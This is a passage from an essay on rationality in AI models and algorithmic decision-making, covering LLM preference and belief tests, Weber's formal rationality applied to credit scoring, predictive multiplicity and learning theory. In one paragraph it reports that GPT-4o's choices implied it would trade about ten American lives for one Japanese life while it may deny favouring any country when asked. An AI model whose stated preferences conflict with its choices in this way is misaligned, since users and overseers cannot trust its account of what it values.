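The larger the model, the better this formula predicted its choices. A model choosing at random would produce cycles like the one about phoning and letters in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. Larger models also chose more decisively, and the utility they gave to a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

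The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers collected the preferences. The prompt allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply, with no option for being indifferent or having no view. That makes completeness hard to test, and Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness only as a stand-in for it. They also asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers. This stops a habit of choosing the first option from looking like a preference, but it also hides the inconsistency, because a model that always chose the first option would score 50% for each outcome, just as an indifferent model would.

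Most of the answers were also about imaginary situations, with nothing at stake. A model could rank 500 sentences consistently by how pleasant they sound, and so have very few cycles, without wanting any of the outcomes they describe. In reply, Mazeika and colleagues can point to the open questions, and to probes that predicted the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity. But a ranking by pleasantness would presumably leave similar traces in that activity. One of their own findings suggests that the result depends on the method. They calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but they note that it may deny favouring any country's people when asked directly. Either the choices or the denial could be misleading about what it prefers, or it may have no stable preference.

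### Three explanations for inconsistent answers

The same uncertainty affects the tests of belief. When the lender's model gives a probability of 0.6 to repayment and 0.6 to default, its beliefs may be incoherent, which would be a failure of rationality. Neither of the other two explanations would involve such a failure. The model's belief may be coherent but poorly measured by the questions, perhaps because the model tends to agree with whatever a question suggests. Or it may have no settled belief about the applicant and produce a number only because someone asked for one.

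Some researchers avoid the problem through their definition of belief. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models that defer too readily to users, uses "beliefs" to mean only the probabilities a model reports, whatever lies behind them. This definition is enough for predicting what a user will see, but it counts every bad measurement as an irrational belief. Others try to improve the measurement. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues point out that a model may look inconsistent merely because it is bad at the task, so they designed multiple-choice questions on which any answer is correct. However, Herrmann and Levinstein argue that coherence alone is not enough to show that something is a belief.

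*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) offers a way to separate the explanations. It treats every answer as a noisy sign of a single hidden number between 0 and 1. For each of 500 cases in three fields, nine models gave 16 different answers about the same unknown fact, including probabilities, ratings and decisions. The fields were screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. The researchers estimated the hidden number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

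For the most capable models, given two cases that a model had answered differently, the prediction put them in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted over 90% as well as all the other answers together. Predictions for weak models were much worse, which is what one would expect if those models had no settled beliefs, though very noisy answers could produce a similar result.

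Some middling results look more like bad measurement than incoherence. Smolin and Wilder described the same decision in three ways: act if the probability is above 33%, act as if missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or take a bet that wins two points or loses one. These are equivalent for an agent that maximises its average score. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was a bet, so their answers seemed to contradict each other. But within each description, their decisions still tracked the hidden number. They could therefore have had one underlying degree of belief and converted it into action differently under each wording. In the strongest models, these differences largely disappeared.

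It remains unclear whether the tests measure the beliefs of a model or only those expressed in a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five separate times, and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. If beliefs belong to each conversation rather than to the model, two conversations can disagree without either being incoherent, just as two clerks can disagree without either contradicting herself. This may partly explain why *From Prompts to Posteriors* found so much more incoherence between conversations than within them. The disagreement would still matter to an applicant whose loan depended on which conversation handled her file.

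## Is a decision by a learned model a decision under general rules?

An applicant whose loan depends on which conversation handled her file has a complaint against the lender, whatever the model believes. Weber treated formal rationality as a property of institutions, so his criteria apply to how the lender decides. The lender can apply the 40% rule or set a cut-off on the credit scorer's output, and either way it uses one formula for every applicant. But Weber expected more than a single formula. A formally rational institution decides by general rules, considers only unambiguous general characteristics, and acts without regard to persons. People can calculate its decisions in advance and analyse its rules.

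### The written rule and the scorer by Weber's marks

A learned scorer can be as general as any written rule. Suppose training leaves the toy scorer with *b* = −5 and *w* = 9, and the lender refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 0.2. The scorer gives exactly 0.2 when

−5 + 9x = ln( 0.2 / 0.8 ),

which makes *x* about 0.402. The lender therefore refuses everyone whose debt payments exceed 40.2% of income. This is almost the same rule that the directors wrote, although it came from data.

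Generality is harder to judge in a model with thousands of parameters. Any set of decisions fits some function, even if it is only a list of applicants' names with a yes or no beside each. But a rule is general only if it depends on characteristics that other people could share. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, imagine a hiring model that has learned an accidental pattern in its data, such as a combination of purple shoelaces, a square forehead and a habit of scratching the right ear. A rule based on that combination is general in form, but it comes close to picking out one person.

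The scorer also considers only unambiguous characteristics if all its inputs come from boxes on a form. Like written rules, it can then make absurd mistakes. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes software that assessed whether ill people qualified for a state-funded carer. In a box for foot problems, an assessor recorded that one person had none because the person was an amputee. A language model that read the assessor's notes might have caught the mistake. But a lender that let a language model read applicants' letters would also let tone and spelling affect its decisions. Because those are not unambiguous characteristics, the lender would be less formally rational in Weber's sense, even if it made fewer absurd mistakes.

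Weber praised bureaucracy for keeping "love, hatred" and other personal feelings out of official business. A scorer has no personal ties, but a model that learns to copy a clerk's past decisions may also copy the favours she did for her neighbours if something in the records, such as a postcode, identifies them. Deciding without regard to persons doesn't guarantee equal accuracy across groups either. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. It has the same type of formula as the toy scorer, and the prisons apply it to both Spanish nationals and foreigners. External auditors found that its rate of false alarms differed significantly between the two groups.

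The two methods differ more in calculability. Weber compared formally rational courts and officials to a machine, because people can predict what they will do. Under the 40% rule, someone who earns $4,000 a month knows that she can owe up to $1,600 a month and still pass. The lender can calculate the scorer's output just as exactly, but the applicant can't, unless the lender lets her try it. If the lender retrains the scorer every month, the result is even harder for her to predict, because she might pass in March and fail in April although nothing about her has changed. The directors could also lower the 40% limit in April, but they would have to decide to do so, and they could announce it.

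Weber also expected people to be able to analyse a formal rule. He classed law that relied on oracles as formally irrational because reason could not control how it reached a verdict. A lawyer can ask whether "income" in the 40% rule includes an annual bonus, but cannot ask a comparable question about one weight in a large network. The obstacle is the model's complexity, not the fact that it learned from data. Singh and Castillo, for example, trained models in which each feature of a prisoner's record carries a whole number of points, and they ruled out any model in which progress in rehabilitation could raise the score. A computer chose the points from data, but a lawyer could add them up by hand and argue about any of them.

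### Algorithms as heirs of the bureau

Several scholars hold that algorithmic decisions continue Weber's bureaucracy in a new form. Muellerleile and Robertson (2017), in *Digital Weberianism*, argue that digital administration has inherited his bureau's three principles of efficiency, objectivity and rationality. In their account, data and code have replaced paper files, and data scientists have replaced the old experts. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* also compares machine learning with bureaucracy, and rejects the more common comparison with an individual's judgement. Even before machine learning, hiring, lending and admissions were seldom left to one person's discretion. Organisations set procedures for these decisions, partly because individuals are inconsistent.

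Muellerleile and Robertson note that people could appeal against decisions in Weber's bureau. Some grounds for appeal can disappear when an algorithm decides. If the lender refuses an applicant under the 40% rule, she can argue that it counted a loan she has already repaid or misread the rule. If the scorer puts her at 0.23, she can still correct a wrong entry, provided someone will listen. But she can hardly argue that the lender misapplied the rule, because the rule is whatever the scorer computes.

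Some of these scholars think the problem with algorithms is their formal rationality. In *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum distinguish "reckoning", which processes data through calculation and formal rationality, from judgement, which requires imagination and empathy. Reckoning can use only values that were fixed beforehand, whereas a person exercising judgement works out which values matter while making the decision. Moser and colleagues fear that people who mistake reckoning for judgement will eventually let it replace judgement.

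In *The formal rationality of artificial intelligence-based algorithms and the problem of bias*, Nishant, Schneckenberg and Ravishankar (2024) argue that algorithms operate through the formal rationality of mathematical optimisation and lack substantive rationality, Weber's term for ordering action by values. On their account, algorithms therefore miss what common sense would supply, and produce bias and poor decisions in complex settings even when their data are largely unbiased.

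Their demonstration began with a close analysis of texts to bring out meanings that depend on context. They then applied machine learning, both with and without labelled examples, and found that the algorithms sorted and judged the material mechanically. Finally, they examined an AI tool for moral judgement. The texts came from 22 sets of user comments, including some about chatbots in financial services, according to a summary by Rennes School of Business, where Schneckenberg teaches.

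The study also offers a grid for deciding which tasks to automate, based on how much values and context shaped the training data and how much the task requires understanding them. Automation suits tasks where both are low, such as producing standard financial reports. If context heavily shaped the data but the task doesn't require understanding it, people should check a random sample of the results. People should oversee tasks that need common sense, such as medical diagnosis.

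The examples are good evidence that some algorithms miss context, but weaker evidence that formal rationality is the cause. Optimisation happens during training, and on Elster's reading of Weber it is closer to choosing means than to bringing cases under rules. If optimisation were the obstacle, a larger model trained by the same kind of optimisation should be no better at understanding a sarcastic comment. The 40% rule was not optimised either, yet it ignores context more completely than any of these algorithms. More likely, the algorithms had too little information about each case or could not make good use of what they had.

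### A rule that nobody enacted

One can also deny that a scoring model decides under general rules at all. It applies one function to everyone, but nobody voted for that function, few people could state it, and the next round of training will replace it. On this view, the lender's consistent use of the function does not amount to a policy.

The lender can reply that it did adopt a policy, though a different one. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes three kinds of automation. In the first, programmers turn an existing written rule into software, as the lender could do with the 40% rule. In the second, a model learns to reproduce decisions that people used to make informally. In the third, which the chapter calls "predictive optimization", a model learns which criteria best predict some outcome, such as default, and the organisation acts on its predictions. The people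 in charge choose the outcome to predict but no longer debate how much weight to give income or job history, because the model learns those weights from data.

The directors might say that their rule is to refuse anyone who is more than 20% likely to default, by the best estimate available. That rule is general, makes no exceptions for particular people, and stays the same when the model is retrained. Only the estimate changes in April. A rule that food must be safe to eat likewise stays the same when biologists discover a new toxin.

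This reply works only in part. "Likely to default" is not an unambiguous characteristic that a clerk can read from a form, so the model mostly determines what the rule means for each applicant. A rule to do whatever an oracle says is also general and impartial, and it also stays the same when the oracle is replaced. The lender's rule is better because the lender can check the scorer's predictions against repayments. But those checks measure how good the predictions are overall, so much remains uncertain about particular applicants.

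### Equally accurate scorers

Suppose the lender trains two scorers, A and B, and tests both on 1,000 past applicants. Each predicts correctly for 900 of them whether they would default. Of the 100 mistakes that each scorer makes, 60 concern the same people. That leaves 40 people whom only A gets wrong and 40 whom only B gets wrong, so the scorers disagree about 80 people:

| | B right | B wrong |
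|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 860 | 40 |
| **A wrong** | 40 | 60 |

The scorers' overall accuracy gives the lender no reason to prefer either one, yet the lender's choice would decide the outcome for 80 people. The number of people they disagree about could range from zero, if they made all the same mistakes, to 200, if they shared none.

Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*, or the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which witnesses give believable but incompatible accounts of one crime. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the many choices developers make, such as how to select and prepare the data or which type of model to train. They do not consider it a failure by the developer, because as long as a model makes some errors, another could make the same number about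 different people.

Singh and Castillo measured the effect with RisCanvi's records. They generated 78 scoring models with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups, and tested them on 1,881 people released from prison in 2019. On average, two of the models gave the same answer for 91% of the people. All 78 gave the same answer for nearly 70%, which left more than 550 people whose answer depended on which model was used.

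They also worked out how much the models could have disagreed. If *r* of *K* models are wrong about somebody, then *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs of models disagree about that person. Overall disagreement is greatest when errors are spread as evenly as possible across people. Suppose 78 models were each wrong about 35% of people, which is close to the error rate of the study's basic models. With evenly spread errors, about 27 models would be wrong about each person, and two random models would agree only 54% of the time. Actual agreement was much higher because the models tended to make mistakes about the same people. They disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the cut-off.

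These models agreed although the points they gave to each feature varied widely. Two of them could therefore classify a prisoner as high-risk for different reasons, so agreement on outcomes doesn't show that the models use the same rule. This much agreement may also be unusual. Singh and Castillo point out that earlier studies often found much more disagreement, including with data from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. They suggest that their extra requirements, such as the one about rehabilitation, may have left fewer ways for the models to differ.

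Agreement between models is not evidence of accuracy either. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) stresses that multiplicity concerns whether a prediction could have been different, not whether it is correct, and that models can agree on a wrong answer because they share a bias. In the table above, the 60 people whom both scorers get wrong are worse off than the 80 on whom they disagree, because nobody has a disagreement as a reason to look at their files again.

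Written rules have a similar problem. A limit of 38% might predict defaults as well as a limit of 40%, and the directors' choice would decide the outcome for everyone in between. But an applicant at 39% can see exactly how the choice affected her and can ask the directors to defend it, whereas someone refused under scorer A may never learn that scorer B existed.

### Is the choice between them arbitrary?

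Creel and Hellman examine what people might mean by calling a decision arbitrary. The word could mean unpredictable or unconstrained by any rule, but a fixed algorithm follows a rule and gives the same result for the same inputs. They conclude that calling a decision arbitrary makes most sense as a complaint that it doesn't serve the decision-maker's own aims. A lender that wants profit would be acting arbitrarily in this sense if it used a scoring system that the evidence suggested was bad at identifying people who repay.

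By this standard, a good borrower whom scorer A refuses can't call the decision arbitrary merely because it was mistaken. Every method makes mistakes, so she would have to show that another method would serve the lender better overall. Citing scorer B wouldn't help her, since it is only as good as A.

Creel and Hellman go further and argue that even an arbitrary decision, taken alone, usually wrongs nobody. To show that she was wronged, the borrower would have to claim that the lender owes it to her to pursue its own profit efficiently, and it is hard to see why the lender would. But they allow that an employer who announces the criteria for a job may owe it to applicants to use them, and that criminal justice carries duties of accuracy that lending does not.

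*When is automated decision making legitimate?* disagrees. It says people would not tolerate a lender that chose borrowers by sneaker colour, even if applicants could go elsewhere, because decisions with such serious consequences call for a justification out of respect for the people affected. That seems right about sneakers, but it doesn't clearly rule out choosing scorer A. The lender can justify using a scorer that is 90% accurate, though not using A rather than B. A university that admits one of two equally good candidates is in the same position.

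Creel and Hellman reach a different verdict when algorithms are used at scale. Suppose ten lenders use scorers that make independent mistakes, and each scorer has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a certain borrower. The chance that all ten refuse her is one in ten billion. If all ten buy the same scorer, the chance is one in ten. A person may then lose all access to credit because of an accident in one set of training data. Different companies' models may also share mistakes if they learned from the same data. Creel and Hellman give the example of a popular collection of photographs. Many image-recognition models trained on it relied on the same misleading cues in the background. The uniformity that Weber admired within an office can do harm across a whole market, so Creel and Hellman recommend reducing it, partly by adding some randomness to the algorithms.

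Randomness would make each lender's decisions less calculable, and Singh and Castillo note that the people affected often dislike it. They propose instead to give each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. On the 2019 releases, this policy wrongly flagged 28% of the people who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for the basic models, but it missed 31% of those who did reoffend, up from 17%. The policy is one rule for everybody, which the prison could announce, even though different models would determine different people's scores.

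Frohnapfel and colleagues would rather tell a model's users about the disagreement. They argue that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific people as well as for whole datasets. They say that if retrained versions of a model disagree about someone, the model can't make a reliable prediction about her, and a person should look at the case. How much this would help depends on what that person then does. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) observes that research on multiplicity generally doesn't test whether differences between models' scores affect the decisions of the people who read them.

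### Better predictions and worse decisions

A lender could satisfy most of Weber's marks and still decide badly. Jemielniak, in *The Optimization Trap*, argues that AI often makes organisations less rational even as it improves their predictions. His standard of rationality draws on Herbert Simon, who studied how people decide with limited time and information. A rational organisation, on this account, notices when its categories no longer fit a situation, and asks whether its goal is worth pursuing. Jemielniak describes four ways in which AI can weaken these abilities:

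- An organisation replaces its goal with something it can measure. One American healthcare algorithm used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed.
- Staff defer to automated recommendations even when they have evidence that the recommendations are wrong.
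- The system treats each person as an instance of a category. A welfare system that requires a fixed address may turn away a homeless person who is entitled to help.
- Precise scores discourage people from asking whether the organisation is predicting the right thing.

In her published reply, *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, Przegalinska accepts that all four problems are real but rejects the general conclusion. Jemielniak sets out to refute a "widespread faith" that AI necessarily improves decisions, and she objects that he names nobody who holds it. Many of the works he cites belong to a large literature that already criticises that faith. She adds that Simon himself was a pioneer of AI who wanted computers to extend human reasoning.

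Her more important objection is that Jemielniak compares real algorithms with idealised people. Organisations failed to question their assumptions long before they had AI. She cites the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which one study traced to routines that kept people from recognising the danger. She also argues that failures like that of the healthcare algorithm are reasons to choose better measures and audit them, not evidence that algorithms in general make organisations less rational.

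Jemielniak's cases involve different kinds of failure. Using cost as a proxy for need is a bad choice of means, and predicting cost more accurately doesn't make it a better one. So an institution can apply its rules more uniformly than before and still serve its ends less well. In the homeless applicant's case, the system applies a general rule too rigidly. Ordinary software with a required address field would do the same.

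Przegalinska is right that the comparison should be with real organisations. The healthcare case shows that an algorithm misjudged patients' needs, but not that doctors working without it had judged them better. She also cites a finding that people with no training predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did, which suggests that neither predicts it well. To test Jemielniak's thesis, a lender could introduce the scorer in a random half of its branches. Besides comparing default rates, it could record how often staff in each half spotted applications that didn't fit the standard categories, and how often they questioned what the lender was trying to predict.

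Przegalinska also reports an argument that formal systems can make organisations more open to challenge, because outsiders can examine their logic. This is plausible for the 40% rule and for a points system that a prisoner's lawyer can check by hand, but much less plausible for a scorer whose rule even the lender can't state.

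## Does dependence on training data rule out rationality?

Even a lender that can't state its scorer's rule knows where the rule came from. Training on past loans produced it, and training on other loans would have produced a different one. Someone might conclude that the scorer can't be rational in either sense, by this argument:

1. If the scorer had learned from other records, it would have given a different answer to the same application.
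2. The reasons for and against the loan would have been the same.
3. If an answer would change while the reasons stayed the same, it doesn't reflect those reasons.
4. So the scorer's answers reflect its history and not reasons.

The second premise is often false. The repayment records of earlier borrowers with similar debts are a reason to expect an applicant to repay or default. A doctor who had read different drug trials would prescribe different drugs, and we don't consider her prescriptions worse for that. A credit-scoring system that gave the same answer whatever its records contained would be ignoring the evidence.

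The third premise is too strong, because an answer can depend on both reasons and something else. A teacher who marks more harshly when tired may still give better essays higher marks. So we can conclude very little from an answer's dependence on training data until we know how it depends on the data.

### Three kinds of dependence

Training data can determine which rule or end a system acquires. The model trained on the clerk's decisions learned a 40% limit, and it would have learned a 38% limit if the directors had chosen that. This dependence is compatible with both rule-based and means-ends rationality. The clerk might have applied a 38% limit just as uniformly at a rival bank. Similarly, a saleswoman's target can be her own end even though her employer chose it.

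A single answer can also depend on how often similar cases appeared in the training data, as when GPT-4 decoded a common cipher better than a rare one. This does threaten rule-based rationality, because the rule for decoding a cipher doesn't depend on how common the cipher is. The threat to means-ends rationality is milder. If the lender's records cover 50,000 office workers and 200 fishermen, its estimates for fishermen will be rougher, but acting on the best estimate available may still be sensible. The fault would lie in being equally confident about both groups.

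Finally, an answer can depend on data that provide no evidence about the question. Suppose one branch retyped the files of defaulting borrowers in capital letters before archiving them. A language model trained on the archive might learn to associate capitals with default, and then give a lower score to a new applicant who types in capitals. The order of the records and the random numbers used to start training can also affect the answer, which is one way two equally accurate scorers can come to disagree about 80 people.

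Relying on things that aren't evidence is the most serious threat to a model's means-ends rationality, because Elster's account requires beliefs to be well grounded in the agent's information. Such a model might still be rational in the rule-based sense, since "refuse anyone who types in capitals" is a general rule, though an absurd one. But it would not be if the lender meant it to apply the 40% rule, which ignores capitals.

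An engineer could find out which kind of dependence the model has by retraining it on altered records. She could change the clerk's limit, remove half the office workers, or put everything in lower case, then see which applicants got different answers.

### What a sample can guarantee

The objection assumes that other data would have led to different answers. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from samples, puts limits on how different they can be. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, presents its basic method, *empirical risk minimisation*. The developer first chooses a class H of candidate rules, which the theory calls hypotheses. For a sample S of cases with known answers, the empirical error of a rule *h* is

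L_S(h) = (cases in S that h gets wrong) / (cases in S).

The method returns a rule from H with the lowest empirical error. But the developer wants a rule with low *risk*, which is the probability that the rule will be wrong about a new case.

Suppose the lender wants to recover the clerk's rule from her decisions. It considers 1,000 candidates, each of which refuses anyone whose debt ratio exceeds some limit: 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 100%. One of them, 40%, fits every decision she has made or will make. Call a candidate bad if it is wrong about more than a share ε of applicants. A bad candidate matches one randomly chosen decision with a probability below 1 − ε, so it matches *m* independent decisions with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad candidates, so the chance that any of them matches the whole sample is below |H|e^(−εm). To keep that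 chance down to δ, the lender needs

m ≥ ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / ε.

With 1,000 candidates and ε and δ both set at 0.05, this comes to (6.91 + 3.00)/0.05, or about 198.1, so 199 decisions are enough. With probability at least 95%, the limit the method returns will be wrong about no more than 5% of applicants. For a class of a million candidates, 337 decisions would be enough, because the number grows with the logarithm of the size of the class.

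Suppose the lender had drawn a different 199 decisions. The chance that both samples lead to good rules is at least 90%, and two good rules can disagree about at most 10% of applicants, all with ratios between the two rules' limits. So the answers depend on the sample, but hardly at all for most applicants. They depend heavily on the rule the clerk was applying, as they should.

These figures rest on several assumptions:

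- The sample has to consist of independent draws from the same population as future cases. This fails if a recession changes who applies for loans. It also fails for a default scorer if the lender has repayment records only for people it accepted.
- The class has to contain a perfect rule, which Sterkenburg calls a very strong assumption. Without it, the method can promise only a rule close to the best in the class.
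- The lender has to care about what the formula measures. Here every mistake counts the same, though wrongly granting a loan may cost much more than wrongly refusing one.
- The 95% applies before anyone draws the sample. If the method then returns a limit of 43%, the lender can't infer that this particular limit is 95% likely to be good. It knows only that a reliable method selected it.

The theory's central theorem does without a perfect rule and covers many infinite classes. In place of the number of candidates, it uses the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of cases for which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Debt limits have a VC dimension of 1. A limit can accept or refuse any one applicant, but given one applicant at 30% and another at 45%, no limit refuses the first and accepts the second. Up to a constant,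 the number of examples needed is

( VC dimension + ln(1/δ) ) / ε².

Halving the permitted error ε now requires four times as many examples instead of twice as many. If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples gives a guarantee that holds for every population.

Modern networks fit this theory badly. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^16,000,000 possible settings. By the formula for finite classes, the lender would need about 222 million examples, but networks often predict well after training on far fewer. Sterkenburg acknowledges that the theory seems unable to explain this. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) likewise notes that learning theory guarantees test error close to training error for "small" classes. Learning theory therefore offers a model of how a reply to the objection could work, but no such guarantee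 for the networks to which the objection applies most strongly.

### No free lunch

A theorem also seems to support the objection. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with the example of someone who gets a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings and tries to predict from the earlier bowls whether the next will be tasty (T) or not (N). There are eight possible histories, from TTT to NNN, and 128 possible prediction methods.

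One method always predicts T. It makes no mistakes if the history is TTT, one mistake in each of three histories, two in each of another three, and three if the history is NNN. Another method starts with T and then predicts the opposite of the previous day's result. It gets a different history, TNT, completely right, but it has the same number of histories with zero, one, two and three mistakes. The same is true of the other 126 methods. If all eight histories are equally probable, every method is wrong half the time on average.

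The computer scientist David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Developers often use cross-validation, in which they hold back parts of the data and choose the method that best predicts them. On Wolpert's interpretation, this is no more justified than choosing the method that predicts them worst. Some philosophers have seen the theorems as a radical version of David Hume's problem of induction. Hume argued that repeated observations can't deductively establish a universal law. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes machine learning as automated induction and maintains that its practical success has not eliminated this problem.

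Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that treating all histories as equally probable is not a neutral starting point. After two tasty bowls, TTT and TTN are still equally probable, so the third bowl has a 50% chance of being tasty. The next bowl would have the same chance after a hundred tasty ones. No method does well because the assumption rules out learning anything about future bowls from past ones.

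A weaker conclusion still holds. No method that works from data alone succeeds in every possible situation, so each must have an *inductive bias*, a tendency to extend the data one way rather than another. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* adds that experience cannot supply the most basic bias, because a learner already needs one to learn from experience. This makes the objection harder to state. If the scorer's answers came entirely from its data, it would have no way to choose between policies that fit the data equally well, such as the 40% rule and one that exempts the rich, so its answers must also reflect something its developers built in, deliberately or not.

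### Rational relative to a goal and assumptions

Every learning method needs a bias, and no bias is guaranteed to be right, so it is unclear how any method can be justified. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer this problem by distinguishing two ways to describe a method. The first treats it as a function that takes in data and returns a rule, so its bias is a hidden part of the method that must be defended. The second treats it as a function with two inputs, the data and an explicit class of candidate rules. Empirical risk minimisation fits the second description. The developer supplies the class, and the guarantee is that, for any class of finite VC dimension and a large enough sample, the method will probably return a rule close to the best in that class.

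Sterkenburg calls this a *model-relative* justification, where "model" means the class of candidates. Such a justification is enough to show that some methods are better than others. Suppose a developer used the same 1,000 debt limits but chose the one with the most mistakes on the sample. If the sample were representative, she would get a limit close to the worst available. A developer who wants accurate decisions and believes that some debt limit will provide them therefore has good reason to choose the one with the fewest mistakes.

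Sterkenburg connects this to "means-ends" epistemology, in which philosophers study which methods can achieve a given aim of inquiry, such as making few errors, while taking certain background assumptions as given. This approach rests on a view that he finds in Charles Peirce, Isaac Levi and Bas van Fraassen, among others. They hold that people always start with some beliefs and don't have to justify the ones that nobody seriously doubts. On this view, it is more useful to ask how to improve those beliefs when new data arrive.

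Means-ends epistemology applies means-ends rationality to inquiry, and it has the same limitation. If the lender supplied a class of rules about the first letter of an applicant's surname, empirical risk minimisation would look for the best surname rule, with the same kind of guarantee. Sterkenburg divides the risk of the selected rule into two parts:

risk = (risk of the best rule in the class) + (how much worse the selected rule is).

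The guarantee covers only the second part. If the best surname rule misjudges 30% of applicants, a large sample will probably lead to a rule that misjudges slightly more than 30%. Simplicity doesn't help either. The guarantee is stronger for smaller classes only because they contain fewer rules, so a thousand sensible rules and a thousand bizarre ones get the same bound.

By Elster's standard, then, the lender also needs good grounds for its choice of class. Sterkenburg admits that developers of neural networks often lack such grounds. They try different designs, whose biases they don't understand well, and judge the results on separate test data. This can still be rational, because a test on fresh cases provides evidence about the selected model that the guarantee for the method doesn't provide.

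#### Whose rationality does this support?

All of this concerns the training procedure and the people who choose it. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) treats the learner and the trained predictor as separate agents. The learner receives a data set and acts by selecting a hypothesis, while the predictor receives a case and acts by giving an answer.

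They can specify what perfect rationality would be for the predictor. For every case *x*, it would give the answer with the lowest expected loss:

f\*(x) = the answer ŷ that minimises E[ loss(y, ŷ) | x ],

where *y* is the true outcome. Suppose that lending to someone who defaults costs four times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid. For an applicant with a probability of default *p*, lending has an expected cost of 4*p* and refusing has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The best predictor refuses whenever *p* is above 0.2, which is the cut-off our lender uses. If the class of hypotheses doesn't contain this predictor, the learner can at best find the one that does best on average. For the learner itself, Hüllermeier and colleagues find no agreed standard, because that would require agreement on what rational induction is.

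A learner can work well and still return something that does no reasoning. In the clerk's case, it returns a single number, the limit. The lender has reason to rely on that limit because it is accurate and a reliable method selected it. But a number has no beliefs or ends, so this doesn't make it rational, any more than careful testing makes a thermometer rational. The guarantee rebuts the claim that depending on data makes a model's answers arbitrary, but whether the model answers for reasons depends on what training built inside it.

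### Is machine rationality subjective?

In *The limit of artificial intelligence*, the engineer Tshilidzi Marwala (2018) gives a more sweeping version of the objection. He takes a rational agent to be one that uses all the relevant information and processes it well enough to maximise its utility. He argues that no machine can do this, because its data are incomplete, its model only approximates reality, and for most practical problems nobody can be sure that the best solution found so far is the best possible. He concludes that machines can be logical but never fully rational, although he thinks they can be more rational than people.

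Marwala (2019), in *Relative rationality*, goes on to argue that machine rationality is subjective, for several reasons:

- Two options may be equally good, in which case the machine has to choose at random.
- A task may have conflicting goals. A stronger aircraft is usually heavier and burns more fuel, and how much weight to give each goal is up to the designer.
- Developers have to trade the number of inputs against the complexity of the model.
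- Machines that learn from data produced by subjective humans become subjective themselves.

The first two reasons are compatible with means-ends rationality. A traveller who tosses a coin to choose between two equally good flights isn't irrational. The weights on strength and fuel describe the designer's ends, and the designer can still choose good or bad means to them. Developers can partly settle the trade-off between inputs and complexity by testing which combination predicts best.

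The last reason comes closest to the argument about data, but Marwala gives it only one sentence. It is plausible for a model trained on a clerk's opinions of applicants, but much less so for one trained on whether borrowers repaid. Repayment doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, although people's past choices determined who got a loan and therefore who appears in the records.

Marwala also claims that a wrong premise cannot lead to a rational outcome. This confuses rationality with success. The man killed by a falling cargo door falsely believed the street was safe, but he was rational to cross it. If rationality required complete information and a perfect model, nobody would ever have been rational, and we could not blame machines' failure to meet that standard on their dependence on data.

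### Can experience teach reason?

In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2023) argues that the achievements of deep learning make it more plausible that rational cognition can come from experience, without innate theories or concepts. If he is right, dependence on training data does not rule out rationality, because a system could become rational by learning from data.

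His opponents are nativists, who hold that minds need a good deal of specialised equipment from the start, such as innate concepts of objects, numbers or other agents. The psychologist Gary Marcus puts the dispute in a formula,

cognition = f( a, r, k, e ),

where *a* stands for algorithms, *r* for forms of representation, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. According to Marcus, an empiricist sets *r* and *k* to zero and *a* close to it, and leaves the rest to experience. Buckner replies that influential empiricists held nothing so extreme. When John Locke compared the mind to a blank slate, he meant that it starts without *ideas*. He took for granted that people are born with memory and with abilities to combine and compare ideas. A mind with no structure at all would learn no more than a slab of rock. The no-free-lunch theorems lead to much the same conclusion.

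On Buckner's account, the two sides disagree about how specialised the starting equipment must be. A frog's mechanism for catching prey might respond only to flies, while a general memory can store anything. Buckner's empiricist allows general built-in operations and expects training to adapt them to particular subjects. For example, many image-recognition networks have a built-in assumption that an object remains the same kind of thing wherever it appears in the picture. Marcus counts this as innate knowledge, but Buckner thinks it is consistent with empiricism because it works for many kinds of data, including some that have nothing to do with space.

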